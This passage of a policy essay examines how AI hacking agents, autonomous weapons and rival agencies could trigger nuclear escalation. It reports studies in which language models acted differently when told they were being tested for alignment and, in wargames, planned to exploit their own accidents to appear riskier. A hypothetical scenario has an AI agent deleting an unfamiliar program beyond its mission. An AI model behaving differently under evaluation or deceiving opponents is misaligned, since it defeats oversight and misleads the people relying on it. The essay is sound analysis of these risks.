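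AI hacking agents could make such judgements harder. An agent's next action depends on its instructions, which may not be on the machine where a defender finds the agent. Some designs, such as the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE, would wait for a set trigger before acting, and until then would look like espionage tools. Diplomats' denials also offer little reassurance, because their own intelligence service may not have told them about the intrusion.

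### Losing the pause

Four days before the U-2 was shot down over Cuba, Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if this happened, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. When it did happen, Kennedy decided to wait. If he had given the Air Force authority to retaliate in advance, it would have bombed Soviet crews for a shootdown that Khrushchev had not ordered.

Leaders delegate such authority because waiting can also be fatal. A warship's captain may have only minutes before an incoming aircraft can attack. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) recounts that investigators found the system had worked as designed and the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Many Iranians believed that Washington had ordered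 the attack. Some historians think this belief helped persuade Iran's leaders to accept a ceasefire with Iraq that month. If so, a misread signal can also push a government to back down.

Autonomous weapons shorten the pause further, since a machine can return fire before anyone has reported the first shot. In a single war game about a near-future crisis in East Asia, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Kreps also warns that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds to AI-enabled systems, so two allies could see the same data and only one of them fire. An enemy under fire from one ally would probably not wait to find out whether the other had agreed.

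### A hypothetical incident with an AI hacking agent

The following incident is hypothetical, and so are both countries. Northland and Southland are nuclear-armed neighbours in a border dispute.

Northland's intelligence service has spent months using an AI hacking agent to copy delivery schedules from the computers of a Southland fuel company. The programme is compartmented, so few people in Northland know about it. The company happens to supply fuel for Southland's mobile missile launchers.

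A Northland army unit sends an AI agent to disable a Southland station that is jamming its drones. The president has delegated authority for operations of this kind. The agent gets in through the network of the company that supplies the station's fuel. There it finds an unfamiliar program, classifies it as part of Southland's defences, and deletes it along with the database the program was reading. Fuel deliveries stop. The program belonged to another Northland agency, and neither agency knows the other was involved.

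By 9.20 Southland's investigators have found both sets of traces. Somebody studied the missile force's fuel supply for months and then cut it off. They reasonably conclude that the spying was preparation for an attack on the missiles.

Southland's leaders assume Northland's president ordered all of it. She had proposed talks the evening before, and they now think the offer was a trick.

At 9.35 the commander of Southland's missiles uses standing authority to scatter the launchers so that an enemy can't destroy them all in one strike. Northland's satellites detect them leaving their base, and its air force goes on alert. Northland's president hears about the fuel company at 10.10.

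She could still telephone, but a convincing explanation would reveal the intelligence service's operation, and its director would object. It would also sound like a bad excuse to say that one agency was only spying on the missile force and another broke its fuel supply by accident. Still, a launch is not inevitable, because Southland's leaders may decide that a real attack would have done far more damage, and wait.

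### What people do in experiments

Researchers cannot rerun a real crisis, so they study simulated ones. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment. It divided 580 players, many of them senior professionals, into 115 teams that each acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a rival of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, and in the second it invaded. The experiment varied only whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the rival's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and whether it learned that the rival had such a weapon against it.

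| Second scenario | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Team had the cyber weapon, and so did the rival | 11% |
| Only the team had it | 21% |
| Only the rival had it | 0% |
| Neither had it | 0% |

The fear of being hacked did not make anyone strike first. Many players said it held them back because they were unsure their own weapons would work. The danger came more from confidence. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with the cyber weapon used it when the rival had none, and 92 per cent did when the rival had one too. About 30 per cent of the teams without it included one in their plans anyway. The nuclear percentages probably come from fewer than ten teams, so they are much less certain than the cyber-use figures.

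Fear of being hacked also led some teams to give lower commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch decision. One team in the milder scenario told its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on their command network, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off.

Schneider told Texas National Security Review that the evidence points more to deliberate escalation than to accidents or misunderstandings. The interview was based on her article *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), which examines all three. If she is right, agencies may affect escalation more through what they tell their own leaders than through rivals misreading them. In the game, players read on a printed card that the cyber weapon had a high probability of success. In a real cabinet, the agency that built the weapon would give that assessment, much as General Musharraf assured Nawaz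 Sharif that Kargil would succeed.

The game did not test this, because each player on a team received the same information, the players chose their own roles, and nobody's budget depended on the outcome. The teams also had no live opponent who could misread them. A better test of agency rivalry would give the defence minister and the intelligence adviser different secrets and different reasons to share them.

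Surveys suggest that the public is fairly restrained about cyberattacks. Kreps and Schneider found in 2019 that people were less willing to support retaliation against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects, as *Responding to Uncertainty* notes. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to see which ones change people's answers, and found that Americans supported retaliation in kind. These results are compatible, since people may support responding with a cyberattack but not with a physical one. But public opinion can only restrain leaders who expect the public to find out, so a unit that retaliates secretly under delegated authority has little reason to consider it.

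### What language models do in simulated crises

In a newer set of experiments, language models play the role of the leader. These experiments are relevant because staff in defence ministries are starting to use such models for analysis, and an agency might one day use them in planning a response.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another, over 329 turns. On each turn both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender up to full nuclear war. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

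Payne also simulated something close to the misread signal. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. Only that player knew it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser choice into the maximum one. In their written reasoning, players sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident made it look more willing to take risks than it was, which would help it keep the territory it had gained.

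Real leaders may be tempted to do the same. But Payne's accidents could only make things worse, whereas a real unit may also hesitate or do less than its orders allow. The program caused the accidents at random, so the experiment cannot show why a unit would act alone or whether better rules would stop it. Each country was a single model with no agencies inside it. The study is therefore some evidence of how an opponent might react to an unauthorised act, but not of how often such acts happen.

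Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. They put every version of each question to each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Actual use made up less than 2 per cent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. So an army staff and a foreign ministry that consulted the same model could get opposite advice, and each could cite it in support of its own view.

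Other changes that should not matter much also affect the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), as summarised by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 under 32 combinations of circumstances. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. The added sentence also changed which circumstance most affected the ratings, from the chance of success in 17 models to civilian casualties in 12. An agency that tests a model before buying it might therefore see more caution in the test than its officers will see in use.

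None of this shows that models are more dangerous advisers than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with people, but the people were business students. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues used national-security experts in a simulated American-Chinese crisis and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts. Newer models have replaced those in Payne's games. A model with an agency's instructions and documents may also behave quite differently.

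### Why most incidents stay small

Two studies described in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) found that governments extremely rarely intensify a cyber conflict, let alone turn it into a conventional one. NotPetya caused enormous damage and led to sanctions and indictments, but no military strike. Cyberattacks can also give leaders a less violent way to respond. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computers instead. Trump said it would have been very different if the aircraft had carried a pilot. Erik Lin-Greenberg likewise found that players in war games responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

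Armed forces do not always push for escalation. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts found that American military advisers were generally no more eager than civilians to start using force, but wanted to use more of it once a war had begun. In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found that from 1816 to 1992 the United States started fewer disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans, but used more force in those it did start. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits this pattern only in part, since the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba.

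Rivalry between agencies can also slow operations down. A hacking plan that the State Department, the CIA and the Justice Department can each delay is less likely to surprise a foreign government than one that a single commander can approve. The 2012 directive on cyber operations annoyed commanders because it allowed such delays.

The historical record has two weaknesses as a guide to what comes next. First, it contains almost no dangerous crises. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, from early in the Biden administration, pointed out that nobody had seen such operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Second, escalation has been rare so far partly because few skilled people could carry out these operations. As an illustration with invented figures, if each intrusion had a 0.5 per cent chance of being badly misread,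 independently of the others, 20 intrusions in a crisis would carry about a 10 per cent chance of at least one serious misreading. With 200 intrusions, which agents could make feasible, the chance would be about 63 per cent.

### Hotlines, deconfliction and incident reports

Washington and Moscow set up a direct teletype link in 1963 because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet officers might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

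Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing, but a hotline is much less useful to a leader whose own agencies have not told him what happened, as Kennedy's had not for the first hour of Maultsby's flight. A rival can also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Lines between military commanders work faster, but they reach only the forces those commanders control. In February 2018, several hundred fighters, including Russians from the Wagner company, attacked a position in Syria where American troops were based. American officers asked the Russian military about the attackers over their deconfliction line, and the Russians said the fighters were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers. Whether the denial was false or the Russian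 officer on the line did not know, it helped both governments treat the battle as less than a fight between the United States and Russia.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is probably the best model for an agreement on autonomous weapons. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other, so it set rules for manoeuvring and warning signals, and the two navies met every year to review incidents. Officers who faced the risks did most of the work, without going through their foreign ministries each time. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement on autonomous systems in 2021. It could require drones to keep a certain distance from the other side's ships, or to show whether a person is controlling them. These rules would be easier to check than rules about software, because each side could observe the drones' behaviour from its ships and aircraft.

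This does not transfer well to hacking. The US and Russia agreed in 2013 to use a similar link for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. But an intelligence service will rarely admit an intrusion to prevent a misunderstanding. Deconfliction at home is more promising, since one official with access to every compartmented programme could have kept Northland's army out of the fuel company without telling Southland anything. That official would need the power to stop an operation, which agencies tend to resist. The check would also have to run about as fast as the agents, perhaps as a list of networks that no agent may enter without permission. But such a list would reveal where the country's most secret operations are.

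Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry a record of what it was based on. These records would help expose unauthorised attacks at home. After an incident, they would also let a government show a rival that a strike was a mistake, if it was willing to share them and the rival believed they were genuine. Governments could also say more in advance about who can approve which attacks. Skingsley (2023), in *Offensive cyber operations*, a Chatham House study of nine NATO states, treats the level at which a government authorises cyber operations as a sign of how risky it thinks they are, and asks states to explain more about how they manage them. If Southland had known that army officers could approve an attack on a jamming station by themselves, it would have had one more reason to doubt that the president had ordered it.
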